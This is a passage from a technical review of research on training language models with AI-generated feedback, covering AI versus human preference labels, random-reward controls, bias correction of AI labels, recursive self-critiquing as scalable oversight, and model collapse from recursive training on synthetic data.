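| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Labeller of the policy's size against baseline | 68% (59%) | not run |
| No reward model against baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |
| No reward model against labeller of the policy's size | 60% (56%) | not run |

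On two of the three tasks, the differences between human and AI labels are too small to distinguish from chance. On the third, harmless dialogue, the AI labels did clearly better. Evaluators marked each response as harmful or harmless. They rated 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's earlier collection, so the result shows only that PaLM 2 L's labels were better than those particular labels for this test. It does not show that a model labels harm better than people in general.

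In summarisation, length accounts for more than half of the gain over the baseline. The trained policies wrote summaries averaging over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and evaluators tended to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the choice at equal lengths. They call the method imperfect because it assumes that the curve captures the effect of length. After the adjustment, the tie between policies trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels is almost unchanged.

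The arm with a small labeller tests whether the gains depend on a large model passing its knowledge to a small one. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. In 56% of cases it favoured the same position, usually the second, whichever order the summaries came in. Yet the final policy's win rate fell by only 3 points, and not at all after adjusting for length. Averaging over both orders probably helped, because when the labeller picks whichever summary comes second, its average preference is near 50% and hardly affects the reward model.

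In the last arm, PaLM 2 XS scored each response from 1 to 10 during policy training, and its scores served directly as the reward. The policy did better than with a reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the labeller's information and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, and it also changes the labeller's task from comparing two responses to scoring one. An arm that regularly retrained the reward model on new responses would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding an outdated reward model.

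Accuracy at one stage was a poor guide to the result of the whole pipeline. Reward models trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices better than those trained on AI labels on every task, by 8 points in helpful dialogue, yet the policies trained with them did no better. Lee and colleagues also had PaLM 2 L label summaries under two sets of instructions. The more detailed set produced a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) but a better policy, which evaluators preferred 59% of the time.

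That test also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. The arm with detailed instructions has nominally the same setup as the main AI-label arm, but evaluators preferred it to the baseline 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the main arm. This 4-point gap is larger than the gap between the large and small labellers.

The comparison between human and AI feedback is better controlled in dialogue than in summarisation. For summarisation, the AI arm's reward model started from the supervised policy, while the human arm's started from the untuned PaLM 2 XS. Lee and colleagues chose the starting point that made each reward model more accurate. The choice changed accuracy by only about a point, so it is unlikely to explain why the arms tied. Both arms also relied on model judgment, because the researchers chose each final policy partly by asking a language model which saved version beat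 the baseline.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

A policy can improve under AI feedback because comparing responses is a good way to train it, or because the judge is more capable than the source of the demonstrations it first imitated. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that researchers had confused these two explanations. Many open models were trained first on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. If the demonstrations were the weak point, researchers could have used GPT-4 to write better ones.

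Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 46,000 user requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They call the model that writes demonstrations the teacher and the model that compares responses the critic. They tested every combination of two teachers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two kinds of training, demonstrations alone and demonstrations plus feedback from GPT-4 as the critic. Without feedback, the policy was trained to imitate the teacher's answers to every request. With feedback, it was trained to imitate answers to 10% of the requests and trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In a preliminary test, demonstrations for more than 10% of requests had added little.

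When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback improved every base model tested, several by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained little. But each model did at least as well when it was trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, without feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The benefit of feedback thus depended on which model wrote the demonstrations, so the two stages interacted.

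Sharma and colleagues ran a small simulation that suggests why. Their policy had 100 possible responses, ranked by true quality. The teacher's responses clustered around the 80th percentile and the untrained student's around the 40th. For feedback training, they drew 500,000 pairs from the student and labelled them all correctly. The student improved but stayed well below the teacher, because its pairs contained almost no good responses to reward. Imitating the teacher's imperfect responses gave higher average quality. By the same reasoning, feedback can make a policy better than its teacher if the policy sometimes produces better responses than the teacher would.

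They also checked whether Llama 7B failed to benefit because its own responses were poor. They trained Llama 7B on preferences over responses written by Mistral 7B, a stronger model, and trained Mistral 7B on preferences over Llama 7B's responses. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model trained | Pairs written with Llama 7B | Pairs written with Mistral 7B |
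|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model raises the win rate by 23.5 points, and changing the pairs raises it by 2.6 points. The estimated interaction between the two changes is zero, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. Llama 7B's poor results came mostly from the model itself, not from the responses it trained on.

The evidence against AI feedback is also limited, because GPT-4 was teacher, critic and evaluator, and no people judged the results. Sharma and colleagues point out that using the critic as evaluator should favour feedback, which makes its weak results more surprising. But model judges often favour text from related models, which would raise the score of a policy that imitates GPT-4's prose. These biases have opposite effects on the comparison, and only human evaluation could show which is larger.

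The arms with feedback also depended on the teacher because each pair set one response from the policy against one from the teacher, which had worked better than using two from the policy. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the critic was comparing GPT-4's own answer with that of a much weaker model, and presumably chose its own most of the time. DPO on such labels is in effect another way of imitating GPT-4, so it unsurprisingly added little to plain imitation. An arm with two responses from the policy in each pair would test the critic's judgments more directly.

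Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. They suggest that people often write worse answers than the ones they would choose, so comparisons provide information that human demonstrations lack. For a language model, a comparison can take more compute than a demonstration because the model has to read two long answers first.

Their objection affects how to read the gain over the baseline, but not Lee's central comparison, where both arms began from the same demonstrations and differed only in the labeller. The summarisation baseline had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries might have gained as much as one trained on its preferences. Lee and colleagues did not run that arm. Lee and colleagues' best answer to the objection comes from their test on helpful dialogue without a reward model, where the labeller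 and the starting policy were the same saved weights. The policy still won 66% of comparisons with the baseline, even though it had no stronger model to learn from.

### Labels with no information

If human and AI labels produce equally good policies, the AI labels may be as informative as the human ones, or the labels may hardly matter because further training on the same prompts would have helped anyway. Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits the model already has, or teach it to finish its answers in the format the evaluator expects. An arm with random labels distinguishes between these explanations. It keeps the same prompts, responses and number of updates, but replaces each judgment with a random one. The gain from AI labels is then the improvement over this arm rather than over the untrained baseline.

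Neither Lee and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues report an arm with random labels. The content of the labels did matter in Lee's study, since two sets of instructions to the same labeller produced policies of different quality, and AI labels beat human ones on harmlessness. For the ties in summarisation and helpful dialogue, it is unknown how much of the gain random labels would have produced.

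In theory they should produce none. In the DPO loss, write $m$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$, which measures how much the trained policy has shifted towards one response of a pair relative to the starting model. If a coin decides which response counts as preferred, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest at $m=0$, where the policy's preference between the two responses hasn't changed. In reinforcement learning, a reward unrelated to the response likewise doesn't push the policy in any particular direction on average. Real runs have finite data, so a policy can still memorise chance patterns in the coin tosses, and one random arm may outperform another by luck.

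In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and give the reward. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, even random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward arm, all 29.1 points would have seemed to come from the information in the correct rewards, which accounts for perhaps 8 of them.

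Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers still dispute three explanations for Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that stops any one update from changing a token's probability too much. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which happens to help with mathematics.

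Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems closely resemble one another. The paper defends its own experiments by pointing out that their training data are not among Qwen's listed sources. This defence assumes that the list is complete, and clean training data would not correct for test questions the model had already memorised.

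The remaining explanation gives a larger role to the strength of the starting model. Its supporters calculate that clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Later work supports the view that the starting model and the prompt account for much of the effect of training on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the random tokens sharply changed the accuracy after 500 steps. Two versions of a model also responded to different degrees when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. A random-label arm therefore measures the effect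 of training only for the model and prompts it uses, so a researcher cannot reuse the figure from another study.

Random feedback may also contain information by accident. In an experiment described in *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B received misleading messages about its earlier attempts, with no change to its weights, and still did better than with no messages. On hard questions the model was nearly always wrong, so a message that it had failed was usually true and prompted it to reconsider.

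The mathematics results do not show that random preference labels would improve an assistant, because a model may have memorised the answers to mathematics problems, whereas open-ended dialogue judged by people has no single correct answer to memorise. The dispute does show that a useful control needs the same starting model and prompts as the other arms, several random seeds, more than one family of models, and test questions newer than the models.

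### Correcting biased labels

An arm with random labels shows whether the AI labels contain information, but not whether they are systematically biased. Collecting more AI labels reduces random error but not this bias. Adding human labels does not remove it either. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of labels, the policy did no better than with human labels alone.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose measuring the AI's bias on a small set of pairs that both a person and the AI have labelled, then subtracting it. As an invented example, suppose an AI prefers the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 2,000 other pairs, labelled by both, the AI prefers the longer response 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The AI's excess is 12 points, so the corrected estimate for people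 is 70 − 12 = 58%. When AI and human labels tend to agree, this estimate can be more precise than the 60% from the small set alone, because it also uses the large set.

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training loss. With $N$ pairs that only the AI labelled and $n$ pairs that a person labelled as well, their debiased version of DPO minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}}\ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

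where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z_i$ is the AI's label and $z_i$ the person's. When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals $-m$, where $m$ is now the policy's shift towards the AI's choice. Subtracting it adds $w_i m/n$ to the loss, which pushes the policy away from that choice. The push does not weaken as $m$ falls, so a flexible policy could in principle lower this part of the loss without limit, and training would have to stop before it did.

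The weight $w_i$ is needed when the pairs that people labelled came from a different model than the pairs in the large set. It is the probability of both responses under the model that wrote the large set, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. This ratio can be very large for long responses, so a few pairs can dominate the correction. If the first model gives every token 5% more probability than the second, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000.

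Xia and colleagues also offer a second method, which estimates preference probabilities directly instead of assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. It limits the size of its ratios, which reintroduces some bias. They report that in sentiment generation, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, both methods outperformed training on a simple mixture of human and AI labels and came close to training on human labels alone.

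Adding an experimental arm with corrected labels could help explain why a policy trained on AI labels does worse than one trained on human labels. If the correction closes the gap, the AI's consistent bias was probably responsible. If a gap remains, the cause may be noise or a later stage. However, the correction applies to only one round of labels. As the policy drifts, the weights $w_i$ grow more extreme, and developers need new human labels to measure the bias again.

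### Judging the judgments

In all these designs, one labeller judges each pair and nobody checks the judgment. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, added further levels of judgment. Two participants answer a question and show their reasoning. A critic reads both responses, explains which reasoning is sound and gives an answer. A critic at the next level reads two such critiques along with the original responses, and so on. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether judging becomes easier at each level, which would help people supervise models whose work they cannot check directly. They measured the accuracy of the answers but did not train a policy on them.

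Each added level of critique takes more work, so better accuracy might come from the extra effort alone. If each response or critique counts as one unit of work, a first-level critique takes three units (two responses and the critique), a second-level critique takes five and a third-level critique takes seven. The fair comparison for a second-level critique is therefore a majority vote of five independent responses, or of several critiques that take the same total work. Wen and colleagues ran both comparisons. They also checked whether critics did better than someone who adopts the most common earlier answer.

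In the human-human experiment, 32 graduates answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. The questions came from Chinese school and civil service examinations and an English test. The researchers randomly assigned people to levels and allowed 20 minutes per question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Subject | One response | Vote of five responses | One critique | Vote of critiques (five units) | Second-level critique |
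|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service questions | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Second-level critiques beat single responses by 12 to 24 points, but much of that gap comes from the extra effort. On average, they beat a vote of five responses by 4.5 points and a vote of critiques by 1.6 points, or one question in 64. The lead over five responses appears in all five subjects, which is reasonably good evidence that critiques help more than extra responses. There is only weak evidence that adding a second level helps more than adding critics at the first.

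Counting judgments was a fair measure of effort, because the two methods took similar amounts of time. Based on average times, a second-level critique in English reading took about 87 minutes in total, and five responses took about 92. In mathematics, both took about 73. Critics also did better than the most common earlier answer, by 9 points in mathematics, so they did more than count votes.

Wen and colleagues tested a third level in two subjects. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote with the same effort, a difference of two or three questions.

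The human-AI experiment used harder questions, on which two sizes of Qwen2.5 did better than the participants. The model wrote the responses and the lower-level critiques, and people judged only the last step. Each cell gives people's accuracy, then the model's at the same level.

| Subject and model | Response | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 / 46.1 | 53.1 / 47.7 | 56.3 / 50.8 | 54.7 / – |
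| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 / 63.3 | 68.8 / 61.7 | 70.3 / 64.1 | 65.6 / – |
| English, 7B | 34.4 / 52.3 | 59.4 / 61.7 | 67.2 / 64.8 | 64.1 / – |
| English, 72B | 34.4 / 65.6 | 67.2 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 68.0 | 71.9 / – |

People answered only a third of the English questions correctly on their own, but about two thirds after reading the larger model's responses. Most of that improvement comes from access to a better answer, since the model itself got 65.6% right. Comparing people with the model when both judge the same kind of material is more informative, and people did better in six of eight cases. A third level lowered their accuracy in three of the four rows. The main results for this experiment include no votes matched for effort, so a vote among several of the model's responses might have done as well as a person reading critiques. Wen and colleagues also dropped questions that the model always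 or never answered correctly, so the figures exclude cases where a confident model is always wrong.

When models filled every level, the gains mostly disappeared. Across five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with ten runs each, critiques seldom beat the original responses. Wen and colleagues also examined questions that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On mathematics problems of this kind, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with critiques, and to 35.9% at the third level. Majority votes using the same amount of compute did slightly worse, but this selection of questions put them at a disadvantage, because a majority vote tends to pick a wrong answer when a model is usually wrong. The selection may also have inflated the gains, since a model that did badly on a question partly by bad luck will tend to do better on the next attempt.

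Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy as a critic depended heavily on whether the two responses it read were correct. When one was right and the other wrong, it found the right answer 55.5% of the time, not much better than chance. When both were right, it agreed with them in 98.4% of cases. When both were wrong, it recovered the correct answer in 1.1% of cases, and two more levels of criticism raised that only to 1.3%.

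## 2023–2025: varying the number of generations

Wen and colleagues added levels of judgment to a single answer, while other researchers have added generations, training each model on the previous model's output. Their basic design is a generation-count ablation, in which they run the same loop for one, two, three or more generations and measure every model against the original target, usually a test set that no generation trained on. If results worsen as the number of generations rises, repetition itself may be the cause.

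A difference between runs can be attributed to the number of generations only if nothing else changes with that number. Each generation needs the same amount of data, the same number of training steps and the same method of sampling text. Starting every generation from the same saved weights prevents later models from accumulating more training than earlier ones. A lineage of ten generations also contains the results for every shorter run, which saves compute, but those results are not independent. An unlucky second generation affects all eight that follow, so experimenters need several lineages with different seeds.

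In the early experiments, each model learned to imitate the one before it, in what *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) calls a self-consuming training loop. These experiments had no labellers, reward models or preferences.

### The smallest loop

The simplest loop needs only a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Draw $n$ samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw $n$ samples from that one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, uses the samples' own mean $\bar x$ and their average squared distance from it. For any set of samples,

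$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 \;=\; \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \;+\; (\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages $\sigma^2$ and the last term averages $\sigma^2/n$. The fitted variance, in the middle, must therefore average $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2/n$, and after $t$ generations

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the variance falls by 1% each time on average, and about 60% remains after 50 generations. With 1,000 samples, 95% remains.

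These are averages over many runs, and a single run can look very different. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, so a few runs eventually reach very high variance and raise the average. With $n=100$, the median run's variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 50 generations, but roughly one run in six ends with more variance than it started with. An experimenter who observes only one run could therefore report collapse, stability or growth.

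Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the variance no longer shrinks on average. The median variance still falls to about 60% of its starting value after 50 generations, and the variance of every run approaches zero with probability 1 as the number of generations grows. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that in larger models, similarly, biased estimates speed up the loss of diversity and removing the bias slows it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) report in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly $n$ generations.

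Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. If an outcome has probability $q$, a sample of $M$ items misses it with probability $(1-q)^M$. An outcome expected once per sample therefore has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, after which a model that only copies observed frequencies can never produce it again. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

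### A language model trained on its own text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (preprint 2023, *Nature* 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, and they fine-tuned the next generation on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the experiment with five random seeds and tested each generation on original articles.

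They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to an average of 34. Later generations did worse in the arm without original training data, but it is unclear by how much. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which does not fit a starting value of 34 if it means a rise from 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the preprint's plots as showing that perplexity rose, then fell partway back, settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

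A second arm kept a random 10% of the original data at every generation, and its performance fell only slightly. This arm also trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, while the arm without original data trained for five. Many readers have taken the result as evidence that a little human data limits the decline, but the extra epochs could also explain it. An arm with ten epochs and no original data would have separated the two effects.

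The loop also differed from the Gaussian one in two ways that affect the severity of the decline. Every generation produced its text from prompts taken from the original articles, so even the "no original data" arm received human text, which probably slowed the decline. But the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such a method over-represents common text even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. Some of the damage at each generation may therefore come from sampling rather than learning.

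The text clearly deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition alone might explain the decline, but perplexity doubled when they penalised repeated phrases. Later generations produced more text that was likely under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

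The paper's theorems cover a narrower case than its general warning about training on web data. In its framework, a generation's training data can come from the newest model, from the data used to train the previous generation, or from the original source. The theorems give the last two sources zero weight, so they apply only to loops that train each generation entirely on the latest model's output. The paper originally misprinted this condition as zero weight on the newest model's data, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*.

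### Keeping the earlier data

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops, mostly with image generators. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes them. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on model output. The synthetic augmentation loop adds model output to a fixed set of real data, and the fresh data loop brings in new real data at every generation. Only the fresh data loop avoided degradation. But in almost all of these experiments the synthetic data came only from the latest model, so the researchers seldom tested what happens when the output of every generation remains in the training set.

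*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of handling data across generations. Under "replace", each generation's output takes the place of all earlier data. Under "accumulate", it is added to the earlier data, including the original. The experiments used language models with 9 to 126 million parameters and TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic, but the design requires only a fixed target. In each generation, a new model was trained from random weights and then generated a dataset as large as the original.

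The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. In the "replace, growing" arm, each model trained only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of training data grew to match the accumulate arm. A dash means no result was reported.

| Model | Generation 1 | Accumulate, generation 4 | Replace, generation 4 | Replace, growing, generation 4 | Replace, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
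| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

Replacing the data made every model worse, and accumulating it made none worse. The growing arm, which enlarges the synthetic dataset, shows that extra data explains only part of the difference. For the first model in the table, the gap between replace and accumulate at generation 4 is 0.65. The larger dataset closes 0.21 of it, and keeping the earlier data closes the other 0.44.

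Sampling had an even larger effect than the number of generations. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, raised the loss at generation 10 from 2.91 to 9.85 under replace. Under accumulate, it made almost no difference by generation 4. A loop may therefore appear to collapse quickly because of its sampling settings.

The improvement under accumulate is less impressive than it looks because, by generation 4, the model trains on four datasets' worth of stories and takes about four times as many steps. In a separate test with a fifth of the stories, three passes over the original data lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. One pass over the original plus three synthetic datasets lowered it only to 2.28, despite using more steps. Adding synthetic stories did no harm, but it helped much less than repeating the original ones.

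Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that generates molecular shapes, and found that the model's loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations under accumulation. With a model that generates faces, the error kept rising under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. Glasses and accessories became rarer in the generated faces, although the model could still reconstruct them when shown a photograph. They also note an earlier experiment on a smaller dataset in which quality fell quickly even with accumulation, but don't explain the discrepancy.

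### The regression result

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression to explain the difference, extending a calculation by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024). In the true rule, a number $y$ is the weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with weights $w^*$, plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ examples. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus new noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

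Under replacement, every generation inherits all the errors of the last and adds an equally large one. Under accumulation, the noise $E_i$ from generation $i$ enters a dataset that already contains $i-1$ other batches, so its influence shrinks:

$$\hat w_n = w^* + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{i}$$

where $X$ holds the inputs. Test error depends on the square of these contributions. If the first model's expected error is $e_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, the error at generation $n$ is

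$$\text{replace: } n\,e_1 \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } e_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e_1 \approx 1.64\,e_1$$

Replacing the data each generation with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated data gives an error of $e_1\sum 1/i$, which grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's if the replacement set stays the same size, 5.2 times if it grows, and 1.63 times if the data accumulates. Simulations closely matched the formulas.

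Accumulation limits how large the error can grow, but each generation is still slightly worse than the last, even though it trains on more data. With the same amount of new real data, the error would have fallen roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The calculation also favours accumulation by treating all errors as random and independent. A model that made the same mistake every time would keep adding it to the pool, and averaging would not remove it.

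### A fixed budget

A training set that grows without limit is impractical and breaks the rule that every generation should have the same amount of data. Kazdan and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the test loss appeared to stabilise, although there was not yet a theoretical proof that it must.

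A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose each generation estimates only a mean, the spread is known, and every batch and training subset contains $n$ items. The batch from generation $i$ makes up about $1/i$ of the pool when it enters, so its noise is diluted and the total error in the pool stays bounded, as in the regression. But each model also has the sampling error of its own subset, which does not shrink as the pool grows. The squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first generation's, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation.

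The average loss can stabilise while rare material disappears. The subset contains about 10% original data at generation 10 and about 1% at generation 100, so a fact that appears in three original items will often be missing from it. This helps reconcile the stable loss with a later warning by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, that models trained on fixed-size subsets can still degrade.

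Shabgahi and colleagues built another loop, meant to be more realistic, and trained models such as LLaMA-3.2-1B in six stages. They added the same amount of new human text at each stage, so the human share fell from 100% to about one sixth. They did not see collapse reliably with fewer than six stages, and more than six required too much compute. Researchers who stopped after three might have concluded that the loop was safe. However, the latest model also rewrote all the earlier data at each stage, including the human text. The dataset grew but did not preserve the earlier human text, so the decline does not contradict Gerstgrasser's result. Each model also continued from its predecessor's weights, which confounds the number of generations with the total amount of training.

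### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's outputs: variance shrinks to zero, rare cases vanish, distinct kinds of output disappear or merge, or material appears that the original source would never contain. The eighth is a change in how quickly error falls as data grows.

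In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues that accumulated data, a standard measure of distance from real face images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same plateau that accumulation prevents collapse. The conclusions differ because the first group counted any lasting deterioration as failure, while the second counted only deterioration without limit. A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), calls a plateau "mitigation" and reserves "prevention" for loops in which quality does not deteriorate.

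The definitions can also conflict within one paper. Schaeffer and colleagues examined Shumailov's theorem about the Gaussian loop, which proves two things: the variance goes to zero, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In one dimension, the squared distance that the theorem uses is

$$(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2$$

It is natural to assume that the lost variance causes the growing distance, but the second term stays bounded. The distance grows because the mean wanders. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the variance part goes to zero, which is wrong but does not affect their conclusion.)

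How far the mean drifts depends on how the variance is estimated. The theorem uses an estimate that divides by $n-1$, which keeps the average variance constant, so the average squared size of the mean's steps stays the same in every generation. Maximum likelihood divides by $n$, so the steps shrink on average and the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds $\sigma_0^2$. The maximum-likelihood loop therefore does not collapse under the definition that requires error to grow without limit, even though it loses its variance faster.

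Averages across runs are misleading in another way. In any single run under the theorem's assumptions, the mean eventually settles because the variance that drives it shrinks away. The expected distance keeps growing only because a few increasingly rare runs drift extremely far. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should ask what happens in nearly every run instead of on average. This is usually the more useful question for a developer with a single lineage.

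The same problem affects the interpretation of the OPT-125m results. The model's perplexity stopped rising, so it did not collapse if collapse means unlimited error. Schaeffer and colleagues say the results meet neither of the two definitions at the start of Shumailov's preprint, lost tails and merged modes. But later generations produced strange text, which meets another definition, the appearance of material foreign to the source.

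### How serious the threat is

Schaeffer and colleagues think that the danger to future frontier models has been exaggerated. Existing web text remains available after each training run, and the leading developers already hold large collections of text from before language models became common. Their datasets are growing and their filters are improving. Total collapse, in which only one outcome remains, would also be very slow. If each generation copies the frequencies in $D$ samples from the previous one, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to $D$ times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the initial distribution. With something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, that would take too many generations to matter. They still expect models to lose rare material, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

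Suresh's result implies that whether a word survives depends on how often it occurs, not on the size of the whole dataset. In a loop that replaces its data, a fact mentioned five times could vanish within a few generations even if the dataset contained a quadrillion other tokens.

More worried researchers compare each model with one trained on real data alone. By that standard, a plateau is not reassuring, because developers expect added data to improve a model. Dohmatob and colleagues hold that the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data approaches zero. Larger models or datasets may not help either, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which they amplified the effect.

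The experiments support both positions, which concern different questions. In most of the systems tested, keeping old data prevents the runaway error seen when synthetic data replaces it, but it doesn't make synthetic data as useful as new human data. Xie and Hu (2026) take the pessimistic side in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, calling collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, generally irreversible, and possible even when the synthetic share is small. Collapse is inevitable in the closed loops covered by the theorems, but the claim about small synthetic shares depends on counting small losses as collapse. Collapse is also irreversible within a closed loop, because a model cannot recover lost information from its own output, but a developer who kept the original data could train again.

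*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks in which several models learn from one another. In these networks, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model receives information only from stable sources. Collapse depends on whether errors can keep building up upstream.

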